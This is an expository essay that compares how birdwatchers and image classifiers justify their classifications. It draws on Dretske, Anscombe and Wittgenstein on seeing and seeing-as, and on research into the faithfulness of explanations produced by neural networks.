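# Seeing-as and the reasons behind perceptual classifications in people and machines

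## The question and the terms it needs

Perceptual classification means assigning a thing to a kind based on how it looks. Both people and machines do it. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at a photograph of a small bird on a branch and correctly calls it a goldfinch. An image classifier, a trained network that gives a picture a score for each label in a fixed list, receives the same photograph and also scores "goldfinch" highest.

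If asked why she classified the bird as she did, the birdwatcher may mention the red face and the yellow bar on the wing, or she may only be able to say that it looks like one. The classifier produces only scores, but an engineer can compute a heat map that marks the parts of the photograph supposedly responsible for the label. Did the classification rest on the reason offered for it, or did someone put the reason together afterward? Philosophers of perception ask this about people, and computer scientists about image classifiers.

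The philosophers start by distinguishing kinds of seeing. A person can see the bird without recognising what it is (simple seeing), can come to know by sight that it is a goldfinch (seeing that), and can see it as a goldfinch whether or not it is one (seeing-as). An aspect is what she sees the bird as, and it can change while the bird and its visible shape stay the same. The computer scientists are more practically concerned with when to rely on a label that nobody can explain. Both groups need a more precise word than "reason", which has at least three meanings in ordinary English.

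### Three senses of "reason"

An explanatory reason is whatever actually brought a classification about. A justifying reason, which philosophers more often call a "normative" reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of the classification being correct. A motivating reason is the consideration that the person or system doing the classifying relied on, from their own point of view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same threefold distinction for actions and illustrates it with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she is unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, since she is faithful, and infidelity would hardly have favoured it either. Othello takes her infidelity as his reason for killing her. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, but her infidelity cannot, because it never happened.

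Calling a bird a goldfinch is closer to forming a belief than to killing someone, and the distinction carries over. The survey article *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion makes some groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, yet she has no reasons of her own for them. (The article prefers the term "operative" to "motivating", since it is odd to speak of being motivated to believe something.)

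All three kinds of reason also differ in the birdwatcher's case if we change the photograph slightly. Suppose the bird is a young goldfinch, which already has the yellow wing bar but not yet the red face, and the evening sun reddens its head. The birdwatcher takes the face to be red and says "goldfinch". Her motivating reason is that the face is red, which is false. The explanatory reason is that she took it to be red because of the colour of the light. The justifying reason is the wing bar, but she never looked at it, so it played no part in her classification, even though the classification is correct.

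*Basing as Conjuring* (2015) holds that every motivating reason is also an explanatory one, so a reason for which you believe something is always a reason why you believe it. Much of the apparent conflict with the Othello case is a matter of wording, because a false consideration can still explain a belief through someone's accepting it. Either way, if a consideration made no difference to a belief, it was not the believer's reason, however good it is and however sincerely she cites it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* accordingly distinguishes the good reasons a person merely has from those on which she bases her belief. A birdwatcher who knows both field marks but went by the face alone has the wing bar as a reason but did not base her belief on it, even if she mentions it first.

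Not everyone accepts the constraint. *Epistemic Reasons II* discusses a case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer in which a lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds decisive evidence that the client is innocent, but he keeps the belief only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the evidence nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Many philosophers have been unconvinced, and it is hard to see how a belief could be based on evidence that makes no difference to it.

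A belief can help to cause another belief without being the person's reason for it. In another case from the same article, a neural malfunction makes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. A motivating reason has to be something that the believer in some way treats as bearing on the question.

This last requirement is hard to apply to the classifier. The classifier certainly has explanatory reasons, because every score follows from the photograph and the network's settings. The justifying reasons are the same as for the birdwatcher. Whether a network treats anything as bearing on anything is much less clear. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) retells a well-known case from the work of Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a system came to equate snowy landscapes with wolves because the wolves in its training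 pictures all stood in snow. The snow explains the label "wolf" but does not justify it, since a husky can stand in snow too. Calling the snow the system's own reason, in the sense in which the supposed infidelity was Othello's, would require a further argument about what the system takes to be true.

People who ask a machine "why?" may also want different things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system actually reached it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that the right to an explanation of automated decisions is really aimed at justification, because people affected by a decision want to know what supports it. They add, reasonably, that giving the reasons behind a decision requires explaining something of how it came about.

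### How the machines reach an answer

The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 150,528 numbers. They enter an input layer, pass through hidden layers and come out at an output layer. Each unit after the input layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights determine how much each unit's output affects the units in the next layer.

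A network gets its weights from training, not from a programmer writing them by hand. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes this process for an imaginary credit-scoring network, and it works the same way for a network that classifies birds. The network produces an output for an example, and the training program measures how far the output is from the answer a person gave. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many rounds, parts of the network respond to particular properties of images, which researchers call features. These are typically edges and patches of colour in the early layers and more complex combinations in later ones. A unit that responds to red faces would make the label easier to explain, but the training procedure does not require one.

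The numbers inside the network are therefore hard to interpret. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, whose bank has refused her a mortgage because of the network's score. She points to one unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, means about her. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her. Demichelis, a self-declared pessimist about explaining such systems, makes the same point about the number 0.42 at "neuron 456".

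The output layer holds one score for each label. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

share of a label = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the labels

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the list has only three labels and the photograph yields the scores 4, 2 and 1.

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Share |
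|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 |
| Bunting | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

The shares fall just short of one because of rounding. Only the gaps between the scores affect the shares, so adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change them. The shares also add up to one whatever the picture shows, so even for a photograph of a teapot, the model would split them among the three birds.

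This output contains no reasons for the label. The 0.84 does not refer to a face or a wing, and the 0.11 for "bunting" is not a consideration against "goldfinch". The score of 4 explains why "goldfinch" ranked first, but not what in the photograph raised the score to 4. A user who knows that the classifier is usually right about birds may well treat its label as evidence, like the word of a good birdwatcher. The user then has a reason to believe the bird is a goldfinch, but still does not know what produced the label.

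Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model can state reasons for its answer. An image encoder, a network that turns the photograph into lists of numbers, feeds these to a language model along with the user's question, and the language model composes an answer. If the user asks what the bird is and why, the model can answer that it is a goldfinch because it has a red face and a yellow wing bar. But these reasons are also output, and they need an explanation as much as the label did. A language model trained on ordinary text about birds could list the field marks of a goldfinch without a photograph, so a correct list does not show that the marks in this photograph affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) builds on this difference between stated reasoning that satisfies a human reader and stated reasoning that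 reflects what happened inside the model.

### Two senses of "post-hoc"

The birdwatcher's "because of the red face" and the engineer's heat map are both post-hoc accounts, because each comes after the classification it is meant to explain. The term often arouses suspicion because it can mean either that an account was produced afterwards or that it was made up afterwards. An account produced afterwards can still be true, as when the birdwatcher went by the red face and mentions it a minute later.

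Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the term in the first sense and counts people's spoken explanations as post-hoc, along with heat maps. He remarks that, for all anyone knows, people decide by one process and explain by another. That alone would not make their explanations false. But Lipton also gives an example of the second sense, in which a college attributes admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when they in fact disguise racial or gender discrimination. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses a separate term, "post-hoc rationalization", for explanations that sound plausible without capturing what led to the prediction. It grants that an explanation which a second system supplies for an opaque model can in principle be accurate. A made-up explanation need not be a lie, since the person who gives it may believe it.

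In computer science, "after" usually means after the model is built. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) contrasts post-hoc explanation with "intrinsic" explanation, which is designed into the model from the start. By this standard, a heat map that appears at the same moment as the label is still post-hoc. An explanation that is built in can still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which some networks weight the parts of their input. Several researchers had treated these weights as a direct view of the model's reasons, but later work cast doubt on that.

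For people, timing also matters because a belief can acquire a new basis. Suppose the birdwatcher says "goldfinch" because of the bird's general look, then inspects the wing and finds the yellow bar. The bar now helps sustain her belief. She is right if she cites it as the reason she now thinks the bird is a goldfinch, but not if she cites it as the reason she first said so.

An explanation is "faithful" if it correctly reports what produced the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on systems that handle pictures and language together, points out that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, because the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Such an explanation gives a justifying reason when the listener wanted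 the explanatory one.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right will not establish whether it is faithful, since a plausible explanation may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge faithfulness directly would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though the highlighting would misrepresent what the system had used to reach its answers.

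A better test is to change the input. Suppose someone explains the label "goldfinch" by the red face, and when we paint the face grey and rerun the classifier, the goldfinch score drops from 4 to 1 while the others stay the same. The shares are now 0.21 for goldfinch, 0.58 for bunting and 0.21 for sparrow, so the label changes, which supports the explanation. If painting over the wing bar leaves all the scores unchanged, an explanation by the wing bar looks unfaithful, even though the bar is an excellent reason for calling the bird a goldfinch. Jacovi and Goldberg call tests of this kind erasure, and note that they assume the parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails if, for example, either mark would have been enough without the other. Erasing them one at a time would then change nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

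*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test should at least be able to count against an explanation, because we learn nothing from a test that no explanation could fail. Beyond that, there is no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers cannot watch a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, whose results can vary by task or model.

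Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves things out, so any method of explaining a complex network will give explanations that differ from the network's actual process on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that looking for a single counterexample is unproductive, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. It seems fair to judge the birdwatcher's explanation by degree too. If the classification depended mostly on the red face and slightly on the shape of the beak, "because of the red face" is incomplete but still largely faithful.

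## Seeing an object without recognising it

Suppose the birdwatcher is outdoors this time, with a goldfinch on a branch in front of her. She can see it even if she has never heard of goldfinches. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of perception on this observation in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969). He defended the theory ten years later in *Simple Seeing*, reprinted in his selected essays (Dretske 2000), where he remarks that many philosophers, and at times it seems most, disagree with him about seeing. Opinion has since shifted towards his view, and Schwartz (2022), in *Simple Remembering*, calls the distinction between simple seeing and seeing that something is so a staple of the philosophy of perception.

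Dretske first defined simple seeing, which he then called "non-epistemic", by what it does not require. For no proposition P does "S sees D" entail "S believes P", where S is a perceiver and D an object or event. Pick any belief about the bird, for example that it is alive: the birdwatcher could see the bird without holding that belief. As Schwartz points out, this leaves room for two readings:

- Weaker: for every P, it is possible that S sees D and does not believe P.
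- Stronger: it is possible that S sees D and believes nothing about D at all.

Seeing the bird might require some belief about it, even if it requires no particular belief, just as a restaurant may require you to order something without requiring any particular dish. Dretske said in 1979 that he meant the stronger claim, that seeing the bird requires no belief about it at all. He also denied that simple seeing excludes belief, so a birdwatcher who recognises the goldfinch at once still simply sees it.

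Dretske also gave a positive condition for seeing, which he called visual differentiation. A subject S sees an object D when D looks some way to S and looks different from its immediate surroundings.

Seeing that the bird is a goldfinch requires much more than seeing the bird. The bird must be a goldfinch, and the birdwatcher must have the concept of a goldfinch, believe that this is one and, on the usual view, know it. However, someone can see that something is so without looking at the thing itself. For example, a driver can see that the tank is half full by looking at the fuel gauge. *Perceptual occlusion and the differentiation condition* (Overgaard, 2024) uses this example to illustrate what Dretske called secondary epistemic seeing.

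Özbak (2021), in *Ignorance, Blindness, and How to Tell Them Apart*, imagines a three-year-old watching her father change a flat tyre. She sees the flat tyre but doesn't see that it is flat, because she doesn't know what shape tyres should be. Her failure is ignorance, not blindness. Özbak adds that only seeing-that can be mistaken. If the child calls the tyre a cushion, her judgment is wrong, but she still sees the tyre.

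### The consistency and continuity arguments

Dretske's argument from consistency starts from the range of mistakes people can make about what is in front of them. With the goldfinch as the example, it goes as follows:

1. Whatever the birdwatcher believes about the thing in front of her, true or false, she may still be seeing the goldfinch.
2. If seeing the goldfinch entailed believing some proposition P about it, then someone who believed the opposite of P instead could not be seeing it.
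3. So seeing the goldfinch does not entail believing any particular proposition about it.

The first premise is very permissive. Dretske allows that someone could see a teapot and take it for a mirage, or for a part of her own brain. She need not even believe that she is seeing anything. Schwartz mentions an experiment by the psychologist C. W. Perky in which people looked at coloured shapes projected on a wall but, because of the setup, thought they were imagining them.

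But the argument establishes only the weaker reading. Someone who mistakes the goldfinch for a yellow leaf has a false belief about the goldfinch, and every other mistake on Dretske's list is also a belief about the thing seen.

The argument from continuity appeals to animals:

1. People share a way of seeing with some animals, so the goldfinch can look to a cat much as it looks to the birdwatcher.
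2. The cat has no concept of a goldfinch.
3. Nothing can believe that a bird is a goldfinch without having the concept of one.
4. So the shared way of seeing does not require the belief that the bird is a goldfinch, or any other belief that needs a concept the cat lacks.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how few concepts the cat has. Schwartz contrasts Dretske, who was willing to credit animals with concepts of their own, with the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who thinks that the simpler animals have none. If the cat has a concept that covers small fluttering things, it may believe something about the goldfinch whenever it sees one, and the argument again supports only the weaker reading. Peacocke's version would support a stronger conclusion, but it requires a bolder claim about animal minds. The first premise also requires the two experiences to be very similar. Schwartz notes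 that if they overlap only in part, the argument applies to the shared part and leaves open whether concepts shape the rest of what the birdwatcher sees.

### The substitution test

Reports of simple seeing differ logically from reports of the other kinds. Butterfill's *Lecture 03* gives Dretske's rule: if two expressions pick out the same thing, one can replace the other in a report of simple seeing and the report stays true. Suppose the goldfinch is a neighbour's pet that has escaped from its cage. If the birdwatcher sees the goldfinch, she sees the neighbour's pet, whether or not she knows that the neighbour keeps birds. In Overgaard's example, a dog sees an accident on the M25, a motorway around London. If this is the second fatal accident there in two months, the dog sees the second fatal accident on the M25 in two months.

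Suppose the goldfinch she is looking at is the neighbour's pet. If she sees that the bird is a goldfinch, it doesn't follow that she sees that the bird is the neighbour's pet, because she may not know that it is. In "She sees it as a goldfinch", we can replace "it" with any true description of the bird, so she does see the neighbour's pet as a goldfinch. But we can't do the same with the words after "as", because they describe how she sees the bird, and she doesn't see it as anybody's pet.

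| Report | Must the bird exist? | Must the description be true of it? | Must she believe the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple seeing: "She sees the bird" | Yes | She need not see it under any description | No |
| Seeing that: "She sees that it is a goldfinch" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeing-as: "She sees it as a goldfinch" | Yes | No | No |

The last row does not include belief because people can see a cloud as a camel while knowing that it is a cloud. A few philosophers dispute the "Yes" for belief in the middle row. They think someone with good reason to distrust her eyes might see that the bird is a goldfinch and still not believe it.

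When someone reports seeing something, the test identifies what kind of claim they are making with the word "see", but not whether the claim is true.

### Anscombe's two uses of "see"

Four years before Dretske's book, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took a different approach to the same verb. Her 1965 paper "The Intentionality of Sensation", reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe 1981), describes a man who aims at what he takes to be a stag but is in fact his father. In one sense he aims at his father, because that is who is there, but in another he does not, because he is aiming at a stag. Anscombe calls the father the material object of his aiming and the stag its intentional object. A phrase gives an intentional object when it gives the description under which the man aimed.

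She gets from one to the other by looking for a further description under which he aimed and which is true of something actually there. He was also aiming at something dark among the leaves, which was in fact the hat on his father's head. Any true description of that thing then gives the material object. If the man had been hallucinating the whole scene and had happened to hit his father, no such description would have existed, and his father would not have been the material object.

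Anscombe argues that "see" can be used both materially and intentionally. When we tell someone that he can't have seen a lion because there was no lion there, we are using the verb materially. The intentional use appears when an optician tests for a squint by putting pictures of a bird and a nest on separate cards and asking the patient to move the handles until he sees the bird in the nest. There is no bird in any nest, but the patient can truly say that he sees one. The intentional object can also be indefinite. Anscombe can see six buttons on a man's coat, but through the window she sees a lot of snowflakes and no definite number of them, although some definite number is falling. She criticises some philosophers of her day for treating the intentional object as a real item in the mind, a "sense-datum", and others for allowing only the material use. *Sensation and the Grammar of Life* (2021)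 emphasises that her own question is about the grammar of verbs like "see", not about what sort of thing we see.

The material use is close to Dretske's simple seeing and passes the substitution test. Anscombe borrows a contrast from J. L. Austin. Someone who reports seeing a man shaved in Oxford has probably watched the shaving, but someone who reports seeing a man born in Jerusalem need not have watched the birth. Nothing about the man's look shows that he was born in Jerusalem, but the speaker did see a man who was born there. The birdwatcher sees the neighbour's pet in the same way.

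Anscombe treats "see" as having an ordinary use even when there is no real object, whereas Dretske's simple seeing always needs one. She also holds that whenever someone sees a thing materially, there must also be some intentional description of what that person sees, even if only in terms of colours and of light and dark. Dretske requires only that the thing look some way to the perceiver.

This gap is smaller than it sounds, because Anscombe does not require the perceiver to believe the description or even put it into words, and she thinks that in most everyday cases nobody does. The cat is a harder case for her because it cannot describe anything, so presumably whoever reports what it sees has to supply the description. Seeing under a description is also close to what Wittgenstein called seeing an aspect, although an aspect belongs to an object that is really there.

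### Unnoticed, camouflaged and blurred

If simple seeing can occur without any belief, the clearest cases should be things that people see but don't notice. In one of Dretske's favourite examples, you look along a friend's bookshelves and see every book without forming a belief about each one. In another, you search a drawer for a cufflink and see it among the other things, but don't find it.

Michael Tye objects that seeing all the members of a group is not the same as seeing each one. On his view, you see a thing only if your experience lets you single it out and ask "What's that?". If you stare at a cross beside a row of bars, you see the row, but you cannot pick out the fifth bar without moving your eyes. Engelhardt (2017) sides with Tye about collections, against Dretske and Bence Nanay, and cites experiments in which people overlook things in plain view. Schwartz replies that Dretske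 never needed cases where the objects look blurry. You can look straight at each book in turn and be able to single out any of them, yet actually single out only a few. That seems right, so a birdwatcher can see a flock of goldfinches without seeing each bird, but she can also see a particular bird clearly without thinking about it.

In experiments in 1960, George Sperling flashed an array of letters, for example three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. Once the letters had gone, a high, middle or low tone told the viewers which row to report. They could report nearly any row they were asked for, but not much more than one. Dretske reasons that they must have seen every letter, even though they had no time to form a belief about each, because they could have named any of them if the tone had been different. Schwartz observes that the viewers must also have briefly remembered the letters,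 because the tone came too late for them to look again.

The best-known experiment on overlooked objects gives less support to either side. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) showed people a film of a basketball game in which a person in a gorilla suit walks into the middle, thumps her chest and leaves. About half of the viewers did not notice a gorilla. Psychologists usually say that these viewers did not see it. Overgaard answers that the results show only that they did not identify it. He suggests that viewers who were counting passes between players in white may have registered the gorilla as one more person in black. But then they would have noticed it and misclassified it, so the case would illustrate the consistency argument rather than seeing without noticing.

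Camouflage poses a problem for Dretske's positive condition. Overgaard once watched a cuttlefish settle on a rock in the Ionian Sea and match its colours so exactly that he could no longer tell where it was. The writer Peter Godfrey-Smith looked at another cuttlefish and thought it was a small rock. Godfrey-Smith clearly saw the cuttlefish, because he could tell it apart from the sea floor and was wrong only about what it was. By Dretske's condition, Overgaard did not see his cuttlefish once it was camouflaged, because he could not tell it apart from the rock.

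In 1969 Dretske held that nobody sees a sheet of white paper on a perfectly matching white wall. In 2007 he held that people do see it, because they see something where the paper is, and the paper hides the wall behind it. Similarly, he argued that if you overlook a friend in a market, you must still have seen him, because the friend blocked your view of the apples behind him.

As it stands, this principle fails. If a tall screen hides your friend while he hides the apples, he still blocks the light from the apples, but you don't see him. Overgaard repairs the principle by adding the requirement that you would have seen the apples if your friend had not been in the way, which is false when the screen is there. He concludes that we should give up the differentiation condition. A defender of the condition could reply that the paper prevents people from seeing the wall only in the sense that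 light from the paper reaches them instead, and that this is not enough for seeing the paper. Neither side appeals to belief, so the dispute does not undermine the negative definition.

A figure in fog is an easier case. Suppose the birdwatcher sees a grey shape across a field and cannot tell whether it is a person or a post. If it is her neighbour, she sees her neighbour, because he stands out from the fog, however dimly. Anscombe discusses a similar case in which someone with poor eyesight sees her watch only as a shiny blur. No part of the watch is a blur, but the watch is shiny and is where the blur appears, so enough of the description fits for the watch to be what she sees. If the watch had somehow caused her to see a roughly triangular red blur in a different place, Anscombe would not say that she was seeing it. Anscombe suggests settling doubtful cases by moving the watch to find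 out whether the blur moves.

### Demircioğlu's objection

The cat and the bookshelf support different claims. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing*, distinguishes them and shows that Dretske argues for both. The first is that a creature can see things without having concepts for them. The second is that a person sees everything that is visually differentiated in her visual field, including things she doesn't notice. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because noticing takes much less mental sophistication than having a concept.

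Demircioğlu attacks the second, arguing that its "visual field" cannot mean the field of conscious experience. If so, to see something without noticing it is merely to be visually confronted with it, which is, roughly, to have it before one's working eyes. Philosophers who think that seeing always involves some belief or knowledge have never denied that this happens, so Dretske's claim would be trivial.

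The best reply first concedes the distinction. The objection does not affect the consistency and continuity arguments, because they concern what the perceiver has to believe or have concepts for, and neither is about unnoticed objects. As for the second claim, mere confrontation does not explain what Sperling's viewers could do. If a letter had only sent light into their eyes, they could not have reported it a moment later. Altobrando (2023), in *The Resistance of the Given*, describes someone who passes a teapot in a shop window without paying attention to it but can later lead a friend to the right shop. He takes such seeing to be conscious, though the person does not reflect on it at the time.

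The reply does not settle everything, because information can be stored and used later without having been conscious when it came in. Neither the letters nor the teapot therefore proves that an unnoticed object appeared in experience. Dretske's defenders also have a reason to keep the differentiation condition, despite Overgaard. If a perfectly camouflaged cuttlefish counts as seen, it becomes much harder to say what seeing an object involves beyond being confronted with it. An account of classification mainly needs the first claim, since the birdwatcher usually notices the bird before she wonders what it is.

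### What a machine would need

The substitution test cannot show whether a camera pointed at the branch and connected to an image classifier sees the goldfinch, even in the simple sense. "The classifier labelled the neighbour's pet" passes the test, but so does "the camera photographed the neighbour's pet", and nobody thinks that an ordinary camera sees.

Butterfill's handout gives three conditions that Dretske proposed in 2006 for perceiving an object. The perceiver must have information about the object, the information must be available to guide action, and it must come through "accredited receptor systems", such as eyes. Dretske warned that philosophers would find flaws in this list. A camera might count as a receptor. It is less clear that the classifier has information about the bird, because it scores the picture as a whole and does not have to separate the bird from the branch. The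 system that learned to label snowy landscapes as wolves had information about the snow and possibly very little about the animal.

Guiding action is a greater difficulty, since the classifier only outputs scores. Dretske compares telling someone that a cup has coffee in it with showing her a photograph of the cup. The sentence conveys that one fact and nothing more specific, while the photograph also conveys roughly how much coffee there is and the shape of the cup. He calls the sentence digital and the photograph analog, and he thinks perception delivers information in analog form, from which thought then selects. A label such as "goldfinch" is like the sentence, since it leaves out which way the bird is facing and how far along the branch it sits. The network's hidden layers may well retain some of this information, but if it makes no difference to the scores, the system can't use it.

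A label-only classifier is therefore nearly the reverse of the three-year-old, who sees the flat tyre but has no label for it. The classifier can report that something is there only by labelling it, even when it is shown a bird whose species is not on its list. Its hidden layers could at most contain the raw material for simple seeing. Dretske also requires that the object look some way to the perceiver, and a label gives us no reason to think that anything looks any way to the classifier. A robot that could find, follow and avoid birds it had no label for would come closer to meeting his 2006 conditions, though we would still have to ask whether the birds looked like anything to it.

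## Seeing an object as something

Someone can see a bird clearly and still miss something about how it looks. Suppose a friend tells a birdwatcher that a goldfinch, with its red face and white cheeks, looks like a small clown, and a moment later she sees the likeness too. The bird has not moved and no more of it is in view, yet it looks different to her. The best-known discussion of such experiences is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), translated into English by Anscombe. Day explains in *A Page Concordance for Unnumbered Remarks in Philosophical Investigations* that Wittgenstein's remarks were in Part II, section xi, until the fourth edition (2009) renamed that part "Philosophy of Psychology: A Fragment" and numbered its remarks for the first time.

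Wittgenstein begins with two uses of the word "see". In the first, someone asks "What do you see there?" and gets a description, a drawing or a copy in reply. In the second, someone says that she sees a likeness between two faces. Another person may see both faces just as clearly, and even draw them accurately, without seeing the likeness. He sees both faces in Dretske's simple sense, so the likeness he misses is not a further object. Wittgenstein says the faces and the likeness belong to different categories. When we suddenly notice that one face resembles another, we see that the face has not changed, yet we see it differently. He calls this experience "noticing an aspect".

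### The duck-rabbit

Wittgenstein's most famous example is a drawing that appeared in the magazine *Fliegende Blätter* in 1892. He took it from a 1900 book by the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, as Alloa (2011) recounts in *Seeing-as, Seeing-in, Seeing-with*. The drawing shows a head with a dot for an eye and two long projections on the left. People can see the projections as the bill of a duck facing left or as the ears of a rabbit facing right, but not as both at once.

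Wittgenstein distinguishes the "continuous seeing" of an aspect from its "dawning". Suppose a woman has only ever seen a rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing. If asked what it is, she will say "a rabbit", and she may explain by pointing to other pictures of rabbits. She will not say "Now I am seeing it as a rabbit", because she does not know that it can be seen any other way. But someone who knows about the duck could say that she is seeing the drawing as a rabbit.

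Then she suddenly sees the drawing as a duck and exclaims, "Now it's a duck!" We would say the same thing if the drawing had been replaced, but she knows that it has not changed. Wittgenstein says that she expresses both a new perception and the fact that her perception is unchanged.

An aspect can also dawn without replacing another. In *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception’s Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, Dinishak gives the example of a well-known puzzle picture that looks like meaningless splotches until the viewer sees a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. The Dalmatian does not replace another animal that the viewer saw before. Noticing a likeness between two faces does not replace an earlier aspect either.

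All these cases raise the same puzzle. When a thing starts to look different, we normally expect to find that it has changed, as when the goldfinch turns its head, or that the viewing conditions have changed, as when the sun comes out. The duck-rabbit starts to look different without either kind of change. Wittgenstein rejects two explanations that look for the change inside the viewer, one that she has a new inner picture and the other that she has the same picture but interprets it differently.

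### Neither an inner picture nor an interpretation

Wittgenstein argues against the inner picture by asking how the viewer would show us what she saw before and after the change. If she makes an exact copy of the drawing while she sees the duck, and another while she sees the rabbit, the two copies will be the same. So the change was not in anything that a copy could show, even though an exact copy seems the best way to show someone a visual impression.

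A defender of inner pictures may answer that a visual impression has an organisation as well as shapes and colours, and that the organisation is what changed. This idea comes from Wolfgang Köhler in particular and from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive parts as belonging to wholes. Dinishak explains that figures like the duck-rabbit suited Köhler's purposes because the viewer sees the projections as a bill only when she sees the whole figure as a duck. What she sees can therefore change while the light reaching her eyes stays the same.

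Wittgenstein objects to treating organisation as the same kind of feature as shape and colour. A viewer can show someone a shape by tracing it, but to explain what she saw when she saw the rabbit, she has to point to other pictures of rabbits. If the inner picture has a feature that no picture can display, it is not much like a picture, and Wittgenstein calls it a chimera. He also suggests a general test for private inner objects, which is to imagine that the object constantly changes but the viewer never notices because her memory constantly deceives her. She would still say exactly what she says now, so the inner object does not help explain what her words mean.

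These arguments are good against inner pictures but weaker against other kinds of inner state. A psychologist could hold that the viewer's brain registers which way the head is facing, and that what it registers changes when the viewer goes from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit. The two identical copies are no evidence against that. Snowdon, in *Wittgenstein on Seeing as* (2020), takes Wittgenstein to be criticizing Köhler and the philosophers who believed in sense-data, and argues that not all of his criticisms are cogent.

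Wittgenstein does not deny that the experience has a cause in the body. He imagines discovering that the eyes follow one path over the figure for one aspect and a different path for the other. This would give us a new, physiological criterion for calling the experience "seeing", but he thinks it would hide the original problem, which was about the concept we already have. *Wittgenstein's Methodology of Gestalt Psychology* (ter Hark, 2024) likewise discusses how physiology misled scientists and philosophers of the early twentieth century about seeing and seeing-as.

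The other suggestion is that the viewer sees the same thing throughout and only interprets it differently. People do interpret pictures. Wittgenstein imagines a textbook that prints the same line drawing in several places to illustrate different objects: a glass cube, an upturned open box, a wire frame and three boards that meet at a corner. A reader can follow each passage by taking the drawing to stand for the object described. But she can also see the drawing as a box, and Wittgenstein has several reasons for thinking that this is more than interpreting it.

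Interpreting is an activity in which we form hypotheses that may prove false, whereas seeing is a state. If the reader guesses from the drawing that the passage is about a wire frame, the next sentence may prove her wrong. But if she says "I am seeing it as a box", nothing later in the book could show that she wasn't. In this respect her remark is like "I am seeing bright red".

Wittgenstein rejects a possible defence of the interpretation theory, according to which "I see it as a box" indirectly describes the experience a person usually has when she interprets the figure as a box or looks at a real one. He argues that she should then be able to refer to the experience directly too, just as she can talk about red without calling it the colour of blood, but she has no direct description of it.

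People who see an aspect also behave differently from people who only know what a picture is supposed to show. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a silhouette shows an animal with an arrow through its neck. Someone who treats the silhouette like a blueprint may work out that two separate bits belong to one arrow, whereas someone who sees the arrow will say so after a brief glimpse. If she then draws the picture from memory, the drawing may be bad, but it will still show an animal pierced by an arrow.

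None of this makes seeing-as an ordinary case of seeing. Wittgenstein says only that he is "inclined" to think he sees something different each time, and he describes the dawning of an aspect as half visual experience and half thought. He also says that when an aspect dawns, we perceive an "internal relation" between the object and other objects. Roughly, two things have an internal relation because of what they are like, and they could not lose it without changing. The goldfinch resembles a clown because of the pattern on its face, and it did so before anyone noticed. This partly solves the puzzle. A copy shows the shapes and colours, which have stayed the same, and the change lies in which other things the viewer connects them with. But it does not explain how a connection with clowns can affect the way a bird looks when no clowns are present.

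### What the viewer has to be able to do

Wittgenstein says that seeing an aspect is "subject to the will", in that we can tell someone to see a figure in a certain way, but not to see a green leaf as green. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, observes that aspects usually dawn on us uninvited and sometimes against our will. He takes the phrase to mean that it makes sense to try to see an aspect and to ask someone else to see it, not that people can switch aspects whenever they like. The birdwatcher's friend can invite her to see the clown, and she can try and fail even though her eyes are fine.

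Many aspects also take learning to see. People can see a triangle, for example, as standing on its base, as hanging from its apex or as an object that has fallen over. A pupil who has only just been introduced to the words "apex" and "base" cannot yet mean anything by "Now I am seeing this as the apex". Wittgenstein therefore says that "the mastery of a technique" underlies the experience. He admits that this sounds odd, since nobody has to master anything to have toothache, and concludes that we are using a modified concept of experience here.

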